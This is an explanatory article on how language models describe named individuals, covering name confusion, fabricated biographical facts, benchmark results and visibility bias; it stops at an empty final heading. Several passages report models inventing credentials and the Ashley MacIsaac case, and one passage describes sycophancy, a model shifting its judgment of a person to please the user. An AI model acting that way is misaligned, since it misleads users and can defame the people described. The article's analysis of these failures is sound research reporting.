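# How language models judge the reputations and accomplishments of named individuals

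## What happens when a model is asked about a person?

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which people ask who someone is, what she has done, how good her work is and what her colleagues think of her. A search engine responds to such questions with a list of pages, but a language model writes a paragraph, and even a short one can include a date of birth, some hearsay and an opinion in the same tone.

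People fairly commonly ask language models about other people, though nobody has measured this very well. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports an Elon University survey of 500 American users of language models, conducted in January 2025. Of these users, 23% had asked a model about people they know and 18% had asked about themselves, with a margin of error of about five points. Since roughly half of American adults used the models at the time, the 23% comes to about one adult in eight. It excludes users who had asked only about public figures or strangers. A later survey that does include strangers comes from Cloaked, a company that sells privacy services and gains from worry about the subject. In Cloaked's *Your Digital First Impression*, 22% of dating-app users said they had used an AI tool to research someone before a first date, and 18% of active job seekers said they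 had done so before a professional meeting. Nearly half of the 1,057 adults surveyed did not know they could look themselves up this way.

People also read what models write about others without opening a chatbot. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 42% use chatbots to search for information and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Anyone who searches for a name on Google may get one of these summaries, which Google calls AI Overviews.

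### The steps in an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Is Jane Doe a leading soil chemist?" In this made-up example, the chatbot might answer that yes, she is a leading soil chemist, and add that she holds a doctorate from University X, is widely respected, and has done outstanding work on phosphorus in farmland.

The name alone does not identify a person. A soil chemist in Aberdeen, a food chemist in Ohio and a novelist may all be named Jane Doe, and American courts use the name for women whose identity they withhold. Adding "soil chemist" to "Who is Jane Doe?" narrows the possibilities. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and prompted models for biographies. The resulting paragraphs were full of claims that were true of someone with that name, but not all of the same person. Because the names were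 chosen for their ambiguity, the test shows how the error arises but not how often it occurs with ordinary names.

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read online that he had convictions for internet luring and sexual assault. He had no such convictions. Google's AI summary had mixed his biography with that of another man with the same surname, according to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025). MacIsaac has won a Juno, Canada's main music award, so a shortage of text about him probably doesn't explain the error. He sued Google in February 2026 and dropped the suit in July, according to Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

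A model can also fail to recognize that a word is a name, such as "Doe", which is also the word for a female deer. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* with more than 12,000 real but ambiguous names. They were studying systems that remove personal data from text, which expose any name they miss. The risk is probably small in a question as plain as the one about Doe.

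Once the model has identified the right Doe, it needs facts about her, such as where she studied, what she has published, and which posts and prizes she has held. Here, "accomplishments" means facts like these, which anyone can check. The model can recall them from its training or take them from web pages it fetches. If it finds nothing either way, it may make a false statement that no source contains, which researchers call a fabrication or a hallucination.

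"Leading" also requires a comparison, and the question doesn't specify a group. Doe might rank near the top of the few dozen people who study phosphorus in farmland but nowhere near the top of soil chemistry as a whole. She might also lead among chemists ten years past their doctorates. A member of a prize committee would ask which group the questioner meant. A chatbot can ask too, but it can also compare her with a group it never names, and then the reader can't tell what "leading" means.

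A model conveys much of its judgment through its choice of words. It could call a researcher with forty papers and one mid-career prize "established", "respected", "prominent" or "leading", and no rule determines which word fits. The choice may also depend on who seems to be asking. "I am Jane Doe", "I sit on her hiring committee" and "she rejected my paper" could each lead to a different description of the same record. Some adjustment is harmless, since a schoolchild and a dean need different amounts of detail. It becomes a fault when the model changes its assessment to suit what the user would like to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

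A model may skip these steps, reorder them or take them without showing them, so they are best read as a checklist for a sound answer, not a description of how the model works. A model writes its reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it. If the reply opens with "Yes", the model has given its verdict before stating any facts, and the facts that follow have to fit that verdict. Many current models write out some reasoning first, which the company may show to the user in full, in summary or not at all.

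### Fact, reputation and verdict

The reply about Doe mixes three kinds of statement. "She holds a doctorate from University X" is a factual claim that the registrar at X can confirm or deny. "She is widely respected" describes her reputation, which is what other people think of her and may differ from what she has done. "Her work is outstanding" is the model's own evaluative claim, meaning one that ranks, praises or faults a person or her work.

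Suppose a model says that Doe earned her doctorate at University X, is widely respected among soil chemists, and has done outstanding work. Each claim can be false while the other two are true. If her doctorate is from University Y, the model has a fact wrong but the opinions right. If few chemists have heard of her because she publishes in a small regional journal, "widely respected" is false, however much respect she deserves. If her best-known result rests on a contaminated sample that nobody has rechecked, "outstanding" is wrong, and a model that relied on her reputation has repeated the field's mistake.

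Facts, reputations and judgments of quality also need different kinds of checking. Facts are the easiest to check, but even they need careful scoring. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) compared models' answers about famous people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. Its scoring counted GPT-5's answer "doctorate" for the American diplomat Susan Rice as an error because the database had "Doctor of Philosophy". One could in principle check a soil chemist's reputation by polling others in her field, but in practice "widely respected" may go back to a single page on her employer's website, or to nothing. To check "outstanding", someone would have to read her papers and judge them against a stated standard, and the model may have encountered only other people's descriptions of them.

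Tone does little to help readers tell the three apart. In Rainie's survey, 57% of users said the model they mainly use seems to act confidently. A reader who confirms the doctorate may well also trust the word "outstanding", even though the doctorate is no evidence for it.

### Where the answer comes from

Part of the reply comes from stored knowledge, which is what a model can state without looking anything up. In the first round of training, a company runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. This training leaves the model with tendencies rather than a file on each person. After "Jane Doe, the soil chemist at", for example, some words become more likely than others. These tendencies can be strong and correct for a person with thousands of pages about her, but for most people they are weak, and the model falls back on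 whatever usually goes with such a name.

Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 50 personal attributes, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names that no training text could describe. The models' answers settled on a single value far more consistently for the famous people. Large models were usually right about a famous person's date of birth or citizenship. They were less accurate about awards, which were among the five attributes with the least accurate answers for Grok-3 and Gemini Flash 2.0. The test may account for some of these errors, because it often cut answers of several words down to the first word, and most prizes have longer names.

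The same researchers then let 303 ordinary residents of the European Union check what GPT-4o produced for their own names. It reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of the 50 attributes, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a first name gives away most people's gender and a surname often suggests a language, so a model can get these right without any information about the person. The test also gave the model the first two letters of the true answer, among twenty random pairs, which may have made the model more likely to produce it.

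After a model's first pass over text, post-training turns it from a text predictor into an assistant with set habits. Typically, people or other models compare sample answers, and the company adjusts the model toward the ones they prefer. As a result, one model might open with praise for Doe while another with identical stored knowledge declines to rate a private person. Staufer and Morehouse found that a small model, Ministral 8B Instruct, gave consistent answers about famous people but almost none about invented ones. They suspected a deliberate safeguard against hallucination, but they based this only on the model's outputs.

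The reply also depends on the conversation, which companies usually begin with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not normally see. An instruction to be encouraging, or to avoid judging private individuals, would change the reply about Doe even if the model stayed the same. The user's own messages come next, and some products add a memory, which consists of notes from earlier chats. If the user complained about Doe last month, the complaint may affect today's answer. Staufer and Morehouse point out that a product's memory settings control only what the product has saved from its chats, not what the model learned in training. Doe could therefore delete every note in her own account without changing the replies strangers get when they ask about her.

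Finally, with retrieval, the system fetches web pages or documents while answering, and the model writes from them. Retrieval can bring in recent news, such as a prize Doe won last week, and give the reader links to check. But the system can still mistake a page about another Doe for one about her. MacIsaac told the Lethbridge Herald (2025) that the false content about him had come from online articles about the other man, and that Google had apologised. The pages may also be biased. If the first one retrieved is a press release from Doe's university, the phrase "widely respected" may have come from her employer.

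### How an audit separates the causes

Readers can seldom tell from a finished paragraph which of these sources produced which sentence. Researchers investigate this with audits, which test a model from outside by sending it many controlled questions and comparing the answers. They change one thing at a time and keep everything else the same, because if they changed Doe's name and university together, they could not tell which had changed the verdict. A researcher can test whether Doe's name matters by submitting the same list of papers under "Jane Doe" and under "John Doe". She can test whether the user matters by keeping Doe's name and record and changing only the opening line, from "this is a colleague's CV" to "this is my CV". She can see what retrieval adds by repeating the question with web search switched off.

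Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, applied this design to advice. They asked models what to do in situations involving a named individual and varied the name, using 40 names that people strongly associate with a race and a gender. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for those associated with Black women. In one purchase described in Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently*, the suggested price was $150 when the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 when the seller had a black-sounding one. Only the name changed, so it must account for the gap. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and this example concerns a price rather than an opinion of someone's career, but the same design can be used to test such opinions.

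One pair of questions proves little. The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a small change of phrasing can alter the content. Staufer and Morehouse therefore put each attribute to the models in up to five wordings. They also needed to separate what a model associates with a name from what it would write about anybody, so they ran the same sentences with "this person" in place of the name. Where a model exposes its probabilities, the measure is a difference of logarithms:

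log P(value | Jane Doe) − log P(value | this person)

For example, if a model gives "English" a probability of 0.60 as the native language of "this person" and 0.63 as Jane Doe's, the difference in natural log probability is about 0.05, and the name has added almost nothing. If the probability of "chemist" rises from 0.001 for "this person" to 0.2 for Jane Doe, the difference is about 5.3, and the model associates the word with her name. Three of the eight models did not expose probabilities, so for those the researchers counted each completed sentence as a vote and threw out any vote that matched the answer for "this person".

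A model can give the same answer across different wordings and still be wrong. Many of the models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" for handedness. The models' consistency averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they named websites where a famous person has an account, but only about 2% of those answers were correct. The set-up also limits how widely the results apply. The researchers had the models complete short sentences, capped the commercial models' replies at about ten word fragments, and used programming interfaces instead of the finished chatbots. They measured what the models associate with a name, which is quite different from the paragraph about Doe that a user would read.

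## Why do models invent parts of a person's record, and how often?

A model with no information about where Jane Doe took her doctorate can either say so or name a university. Its first round of training favours naming one, because the words "Jane Doe holds a doctorate from" are almost always followed by a university. Companies then use post-training to teach the model to decline to answer. Where that fails, the model states a fabricated degree in the same tone as a real one. Researchers can explain much of why this happens, but they know less about how often it happens to ordinary people, since the published tests mostly use people with some public record.

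### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They began with a name the model didn't recognise, Michael Batkin. When given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing as a chat question, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. The researchers then looked for what post-training had added to block the guess.

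A model's activity at any moment consists of many numbers that mean little individually. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce much of that activity using "features", units that each tend to become active for one recognizable thing, such as Texas or a first name. They could then trace which features raised or lowered which others on the way to an answer. The trace is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by turning features up or down in that model and checking whether the reply changed.

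In rough outline, any chat question activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, and an unfamiliar person's name strengthens them. A name that appears in plenty of text, such as Michael Jordan, activates a different group, which the researchers labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball" when asked about his sport. When the researchers artificially turned up the "known" features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

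This arrangement can fail because a name can trigger the switch even when the model lacks the particular fact requested. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model offered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they asked for a paper by Joshua Batson, a less famous member of their team, the model declined without any intervention because it did not recognize his name.

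If other models work this way, the people most at risk are those whom a model recognizes but has few details about. The programmer Simon Willison reported a case that fits this pattern, although nobody traced its cause. He regularly asks new models to write a conference biography of him to see how much they have learned. Olmo 3 32B Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it replies, correctly connected him with SQLite and his project Datasette, but wrongly described him as a co-founder of the AI company Cohere and an employee of Anthropic. Both errors appeared in its reasoning, where it had no source to check them against.

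*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence for the switch, from Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched the models' internal activity for patterns that appeared almost exclusively with one group. The pattern for unknown entities appeared even for "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of Michael Jordan.

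Next, Ferrando and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities while adding or removing these patterns. Adding the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known player. Removing that pattern from the model cut refusals sharply. In one example, adding the "known" pattern led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had otherwise declined to describe. The researchers had found the patterns with a tool trained on the version of the model that had no chat training, so post-training seems to have reused a recognition signal that was already there.

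Both groups report results that complicate this explanation. Adding the "known" pattern lowered Gemma's refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were weaker in the larger models, none of which was large by commercial standards. Lindsey and colleagues had to push features far beyond their usual strength to change the replies, and turning up the "unknown name" features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The experiments are good evidence that such a switch exists and can misfire, but they don't show what share of all fabrications it causes or whether it works the same way in the much stronger models of late 2026.

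### Facts that appear only once

The recognition switch determines whether a model answers at all. The facts the model can draw on depend on its training text, and some facts are much harder to learn from text than others. A model can often infer Doe's native language from her name, but it can't infer her birthday from other facts, so if it hasn't stored the date it can only guess.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes tests using facts about its first author, Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation.

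| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| Actual dissertation | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

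All three invented titles are plausible for a computer scientist with his interests, and GPT-4o even names the right university. A reader who checked only the university would probably believe the rest.

The same paper estimates how often such errors should occur, using an idea from Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads a large sample of statements about birthdays, and one statement in five concerns a person who appears in the sample only once. Turing's estimate is that about one in five of the statements still to come will concern people who have not appeared at all. A model that imitates the text faithfully will mention such people about as often as the text does, and it will have to guess their birthdays. Kalai and Vempala proved an early version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper adds questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

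Let N be the number of training examples, each of which pairs a question with an answer or with "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by N. Let m be the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate then satisfies

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

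where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Take birthdays, 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration. The two middle terms come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, and with ten thousand the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

The result depends on several conditions, which a person's record meets to varying degrees. It assumes that each right answer is a random draw, independent of every other fact. This is nearly true of birthdays but much less true of universities. A chemist who teaches in Aberdeen is more likely than most to have studied in Scotland, and a model can use such patterns to err less often than the bound would allow. There must also be many possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether Doe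 won a certain medal, m is 1, so the formula subtracts 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the training text contains no errors, though Kalai and colleagues expect the many errors in real text to make models err more. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the error term in the older version of the bound grows with the size of the training text relative to the number of statements missing from it. For a large enough text, that version guarantees nothing without a further assumption.

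Calibration matters most for chatbots. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance. The δ in the formula is a looser measure of calibration. It compares how often the model's own output and the real text fall among the statements that the model rates as fairly probable. The first round of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training has no such effect and can leave a model poorly calibrated.

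The bound therefore applies to the model before post-training, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors. The first round of training does not produce such a program because it would imitate human text poorly.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

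Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it would only be guessing, but this happens only partly. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. They looked at ten widely used benchmarks, the tests companies use to compare models. Nine of them mark each answer as right or wrong and give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

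A short calculation shows what such grading rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the examiner picks. If the model's chance of being right is p, then on average an answer earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p − t. Answering therefore scores higher on average than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. When t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure of Doe's university would lose 3 points on average by naming it, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. When t is 0, wrong answers lose no points and the average score is p, so any guess with some chance of being right is better on average than abstaining, even a random birthday with a 1 in 365 chance.

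Models differ widely in how much they guess, but their accuracy scores barely reflect this. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined one. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but if each wrong answer lost a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5, it would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

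Kalai and colleagues propose that mainstream benchmarks state the threshold in each question's instructions so that a model can adjust to it. They argue from incentives, proving which strategy scores best under each scheme, but they do not train otherwise identical models under different schemes and compare the resulting biographies. The drop from 75 wrong answers to 26 shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing with almost no loss of accuracy, although the two models also differ in other ways.

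### Two people under one name

A model can also get a biography wrong by combining true facts about different people who share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, whose 500 ambiguous names came up earlier, gives the example of Dick Hanley, the name of both a figure from American football and a swimmer. Text about both men uses the same name, so training makes facts about either man more likely to follow it. A reply that opens with the football career may therefore include a fact from the swimmer's life a few sentences later. The recognition switch presumably doesn't prevent this, because the name is familiar.

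Retrieval does not necessarily help either, since a search for "Dick Hanley" can return pages about both men. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes a blended paragraph in which Wikipedia supports each statement. FActScore, a widely used method for grading biographies, gives that paragraph 100% because it checks the statements one at a time, without checking whether they concern the same man. Merging can attach another person's prize to Doe, or another person's conviction, as happened to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. A test that checks each statement separately may count either error as correct.

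### How often models get people wrong

*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) introduced the metric of that name and used it to score three systems' biographies of 183 people. The people came from Wikidata, had Wikipedia pages, and varied in nationality, profession and fame. Annotators split the biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the statements from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity, which searched the web. All three were less accurate about less well-known people. These figures come from an early generation of chatbots and somewhat overstate the errors, because a true statement missing from Wikipedia counts against the model.

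Two years later OpenAI reused the prompts. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the safety reports the company publishes with its models, another model listed the claims in each biography and looked them up online. In that report's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the share of false claims is 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 24.2% for its predecessor, o3. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 scores, because this time the checker was a model that could search the whole web. Still, the improvement within OpenAI's own comparison is large.

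A low error rate per claim can make a whole biography look more reliable than it is. If biographies contain 30 claims each, and each claim has a 3.7% chance of being false, independently of the others, about two biographies in three will contain at least one falsehood. The people in these prompts were also chosen to be notable, so the rate may not hold for an ordinary soil chemist.

OpenAI has a more direct test, PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) reports how often each model answered correctly and how often it answered incorrectly, which the company calls the hallucination rate. Unlike "fabrication" as used here, that rate includes errors that a model may have copied from a source. In the table below, the first four rows come from OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (February 2025), and the last three come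 from the report that OpenAI published in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Of the seven systems, only deep research, a tool that browses the web at length before it writes, could look anything up.

| System | Right | Wrong | No definite answer | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it failed to get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% |
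| o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| o3-mini | 22% | 15% | 63% | 19% |
| Deep research | 86% | 13% | 1% | 93% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 36% | 28% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30% | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16% | 53% | 31% | 63% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two, assuming that both rates cover all the questions, as they do in OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA. They change how the models compare. Among the systems without web access, o3-mini has the lowest rate of wrong answers even though it held few facts about the people in the test, because it declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the time. The larger gpt-oss model gave more right answers than o3-mini, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI expected poor results from gpt-oss because smaller models hold fewer facts, but o3-mini shows that a model can hold few facts and still mostly avoid stating false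 ones.

Newer models did not steadily improve on PersonQA. Techzine reported a hallucination rate of 19% for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and the rate then rose with o3. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones, and said it did not yet understand the cause. eWeek reported rates from 13% to 52% across the models on OpenAI's hub that year. OpenAI then relied on other tests. The GPT-5 report has no PersonQA result, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* of October 2025 gives only SimpleQA results. The August 2025 figures are more than a year old and come from small models.

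The available figures on guessing by 2026 models come from a test that is not about people, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It consists of 6,000 questions across six domains, which a model generated from academic and industry sources. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong guesses among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, the same quantity as in the last column of the table above. By this definition, o4-mini's 75 wrong answers in the SimpleQA example become a rate of 99%, because it failed to answer 76 questions correctly and guessed on all but one of them.

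On a results page from Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and the highest accuracy is 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A model gets a low hallucination rate by declining questions it can't answer, as o3-mini mostly did on PersonQA, so a low rate doesn't show wide knowledge. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so a model with 67% accuracy and a 50% rate would give a wrong answer to about one question in six, not half of them. No one has measured how these models respond to a question like where Jane Doe studied.

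These tests also don't show how often models invent each kind of fact, such as a degree, a prize or a paper. PersonQA covers 18 categories of facts, but OpenAI publishes only the totals. The cases of Karpathy, Kalai and Willison show that models can invent papers, dissertations and jobs for real people. All three men work in or write about AI, and two of the cases come from researchers who were looking for errors, so these cases can't show how common such inventions are.

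### What searching repairs

The best evidence that retrieval helps comes from OpenAI's biography test, which the company ran on the same models with and without web access. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows false claims at 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3, each about three-quarters lower than without web access. The PersonQA figures also suggest that retrieval helps, but they are weaker evidence because deep research differs from the other models in more than its web access. OpenAI also found that some of the answers counted in deep research's 13% were correct and the test's answer key was out of date, for example because a well-known person had since had more children.

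Deep research, however, gave a definite answer to about 99% of the questions, so it almost always answered even when its searches didn't settle the matter. Kalai and colleagues predict this, because a grading scheme that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing whether or not the model can search. For Doe, whose only web page may be a staff listing, a search will often find little, and the incentive to guess is then as strong as it is without search.

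A system can also find the right page and misreport it. In tests by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. The tests covered news of all kinds, so the figure is not a rate of errors about people, but it does show that a respectable source may not support the sentence that cites it. A reader can catch this error by opening the link, whereas a claim from the model's stored knowledge is harder to check.

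Omissions are harder to catch. Willison (2025), who had good results with tools like deep research, pointed out that checking the references exposes most hallucinations but not details that the searches missed. A report on Doe might cite five real papers correctly but miss the retraction of a sixth, or the prize that her colleagues consider her main distinction. Every sentence in the report would be accurate, but calling her "outstanding" or "little known" on the basis of it would still be wrong.

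Many products do not search the web. ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 report that many requests through its programming interface, which other companies use to build software, do not use browsing. If a recruiter's software summarizes applicants through that interface, the summaries may come partly from the model's stored knowledge, with error rates closer to those of the models that could not look anything up.

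## Whose achievements do models know about?

Suppose two soil chemists, Jane Doe and a rival, do equally good work and have the same number of papers and citations. The rival gave her main method a memorable name, has talked about it on podcasts and has a Wikipedia page. A model trained on this text can name the rival's method and employer, but can recall little about Doe beyond her field. If a user asks which of them is the leading soil chemist, the model will probably pick the rival. Even if every fact it offers in support is true, the comparison is wrong, because the rival's career looks larger only because more has been written about it.

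Visibility here means how much text about a person the training data contained or a search can find. Researchers study its effect mainly by giving models a name and checking whether they can state anything specific about the person, or by asking for a list of leading people and comparing it with a database. Neither test involves rating anyone, but a model can't credit someone with a discovery it has no information about, and a committee that considers only the ten names a model lists will overlook everyone else.

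### Which names models recognize

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that the more training documents bear on a question, the more likely a model is to answer it correctly. Companies rarely publish the text they train on, so researchers who study commercial models usually can't count these documents and rely instead on stand-ins such as citations, Wikipedia pages and page views.

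*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 36 models without web search on 4,685 people, software tools and other named things. Each prompt gave a name with a role, an employer and a field, and asked what the model knew. Another model read the replies and gave credit only for a correct, specific fact that nobody could guess from the prompt. A person's score is the share of models that earned credit, so 0.5 means that 18 models did. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, which suggests that fabrications rarely earned credit.

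| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates | above 0.95 |
| Originators of named AI methods | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 0.53 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Putnam Fellows (top scorers in a North American university mathematics contest) | 0.34 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 |
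| Authors listed on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

Li and Shi conclude that models recognize people through the named things they have made. A method's name recurs in the papers and tutorials that use it, often next to its originator's, while a medal may appear only as one line in a table of results. The creation usually scores higher than its maker. The software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, 0.22. The programmer Simon Willison also scored lower than his project Datasette.

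The comparison with medallists is not quite fair, since all the working researchers have a citation record and some medallists may never have published. But it does show that a model can have almost no information about someone who has earned a very selective distinction. Citations don't predict recognition well either. Among 603 working researchers, citation counts and the h-index, which combines output with citations, each explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores.

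*Remembering Unequally* (2025) prompted three models to list researchers' coauthors and found that they did better on average for highly cited researchers, although the results were more even in clinical medicine and parts of Africa. One reply reproduced in the paper gave five names as an example of what a search might return, with an instruction to verify them.

Models may be more likely to recognize something that drew a short burst of attention than something that drew modest attention for a long time. Li and Shi tested this with 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, measuring attention by daily views of each event's Wikipedia page. The height of the peak explained 34% of the variation in recognition, and duration added less than five percentage points. If the same pattern holds for people, a model could be more likely to know about one week of scandal than a decade of steady work, but Li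 and Shi tested only events.

Asking a model how well it knows someone doesn't get around the problem. When Li and Shi had models pick which of two names they recognized better, the answers correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel knew each name, but had almost no relation to what that model could state about the people it did know. A model that calls Doe "little known" may therefore be guessing fairly well at her fame, but it isn't reporting what it can recall about her.

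Newer models recognize more names. Li and Shi estimate the rise at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 a year across model generations, so the scores in the table will soon be out of date. The order of the groups will probably hold for longer, since it stayed the same when they reworded the prompts and when they used judges from three companies.

### Equal records, unequal recognition

To isolate visibility, researchers have to compare people with similar records. In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) attempted this with 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex, a public database of research. They asked three models from 2024 for a profile of each physicist, let them answer "Not recognized", and checked the profiles against the records. They then estimated each group's chance of recognition, adjusting for citations, number of publications and career stage. For comparison,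 they estimated each group's chance of having a Wikipedia or Wikidata entry in the same way.

| Physicists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.52% | 0.59% | 0.45% | 1.12% |
| Men | 2.34% | 1.16% | 0.69% | 1.07% |
| North America | 3.28% | 1.64% | 1.02% | 1.63% |
| Western Europe | 2.30% | 1.09% | 0.58% | 1.06% |
| Asia | 0.78% | 0.65% | 0.31% | 0.60% |
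| Africa | 0.90% | 0.60% | 0.37% | 0.55% |

The models failed to recognize nearly all of these physicists, of either sex and from every region. Claude was three and a half times as likely to recognize a man as a woman, but only about one and a half times as likely after adjusting for citations and seniority. Differences in those two factors account for much of the raw gap, but not all of it. Among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognized 71% of the men and 57% of the women. That ratio is smaller, but it affects far more people who could reasonably be called leading physicists.

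Wikipedia shows no gender gap after the adjustment, so its coverage can't by itself explain the gap in the models. But a physicist in North America is about 2.7 times as likely to have a Wikipedia entry as one in Asia with a similar record, and the models' ratios range from 2.5 for Gemini to 4.2 for Claude. The models may be reproducing Wikipedia's uneven regional coverage, or both may reflect a shortage of English text about physicists in Asia.

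Li and Shi found a similar gap between universities. At the same level of citations, the models they tested recognized computer scientists at MIT and Berkeley more often than those at UC San Diego and UC Irvine. They also report average scores of 0.64 for researchers in the United States, 0.33 for China and 0.26 for India. They apparently did not match these researchers on citations, so some of the difference may come from the researchers' records. Li and Shi attribute both patterns to the newsletters, podcasts and tutorials that surround American researchers. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much such text exists about each person.

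Citations are also an imperfect control for merit. If women or researchers in poorer countries receive fewer citations for work of the same quality, then those who match other researchers' citation counts tend to have done better work, and adjusting for citations hides part of their disadvantage. If American researchers' best work is better in ways that citations don't reflect, the adjustment exaggerates the disadvantage of researchers elsewhere.

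### Does a Wikipedia page cause recognition?

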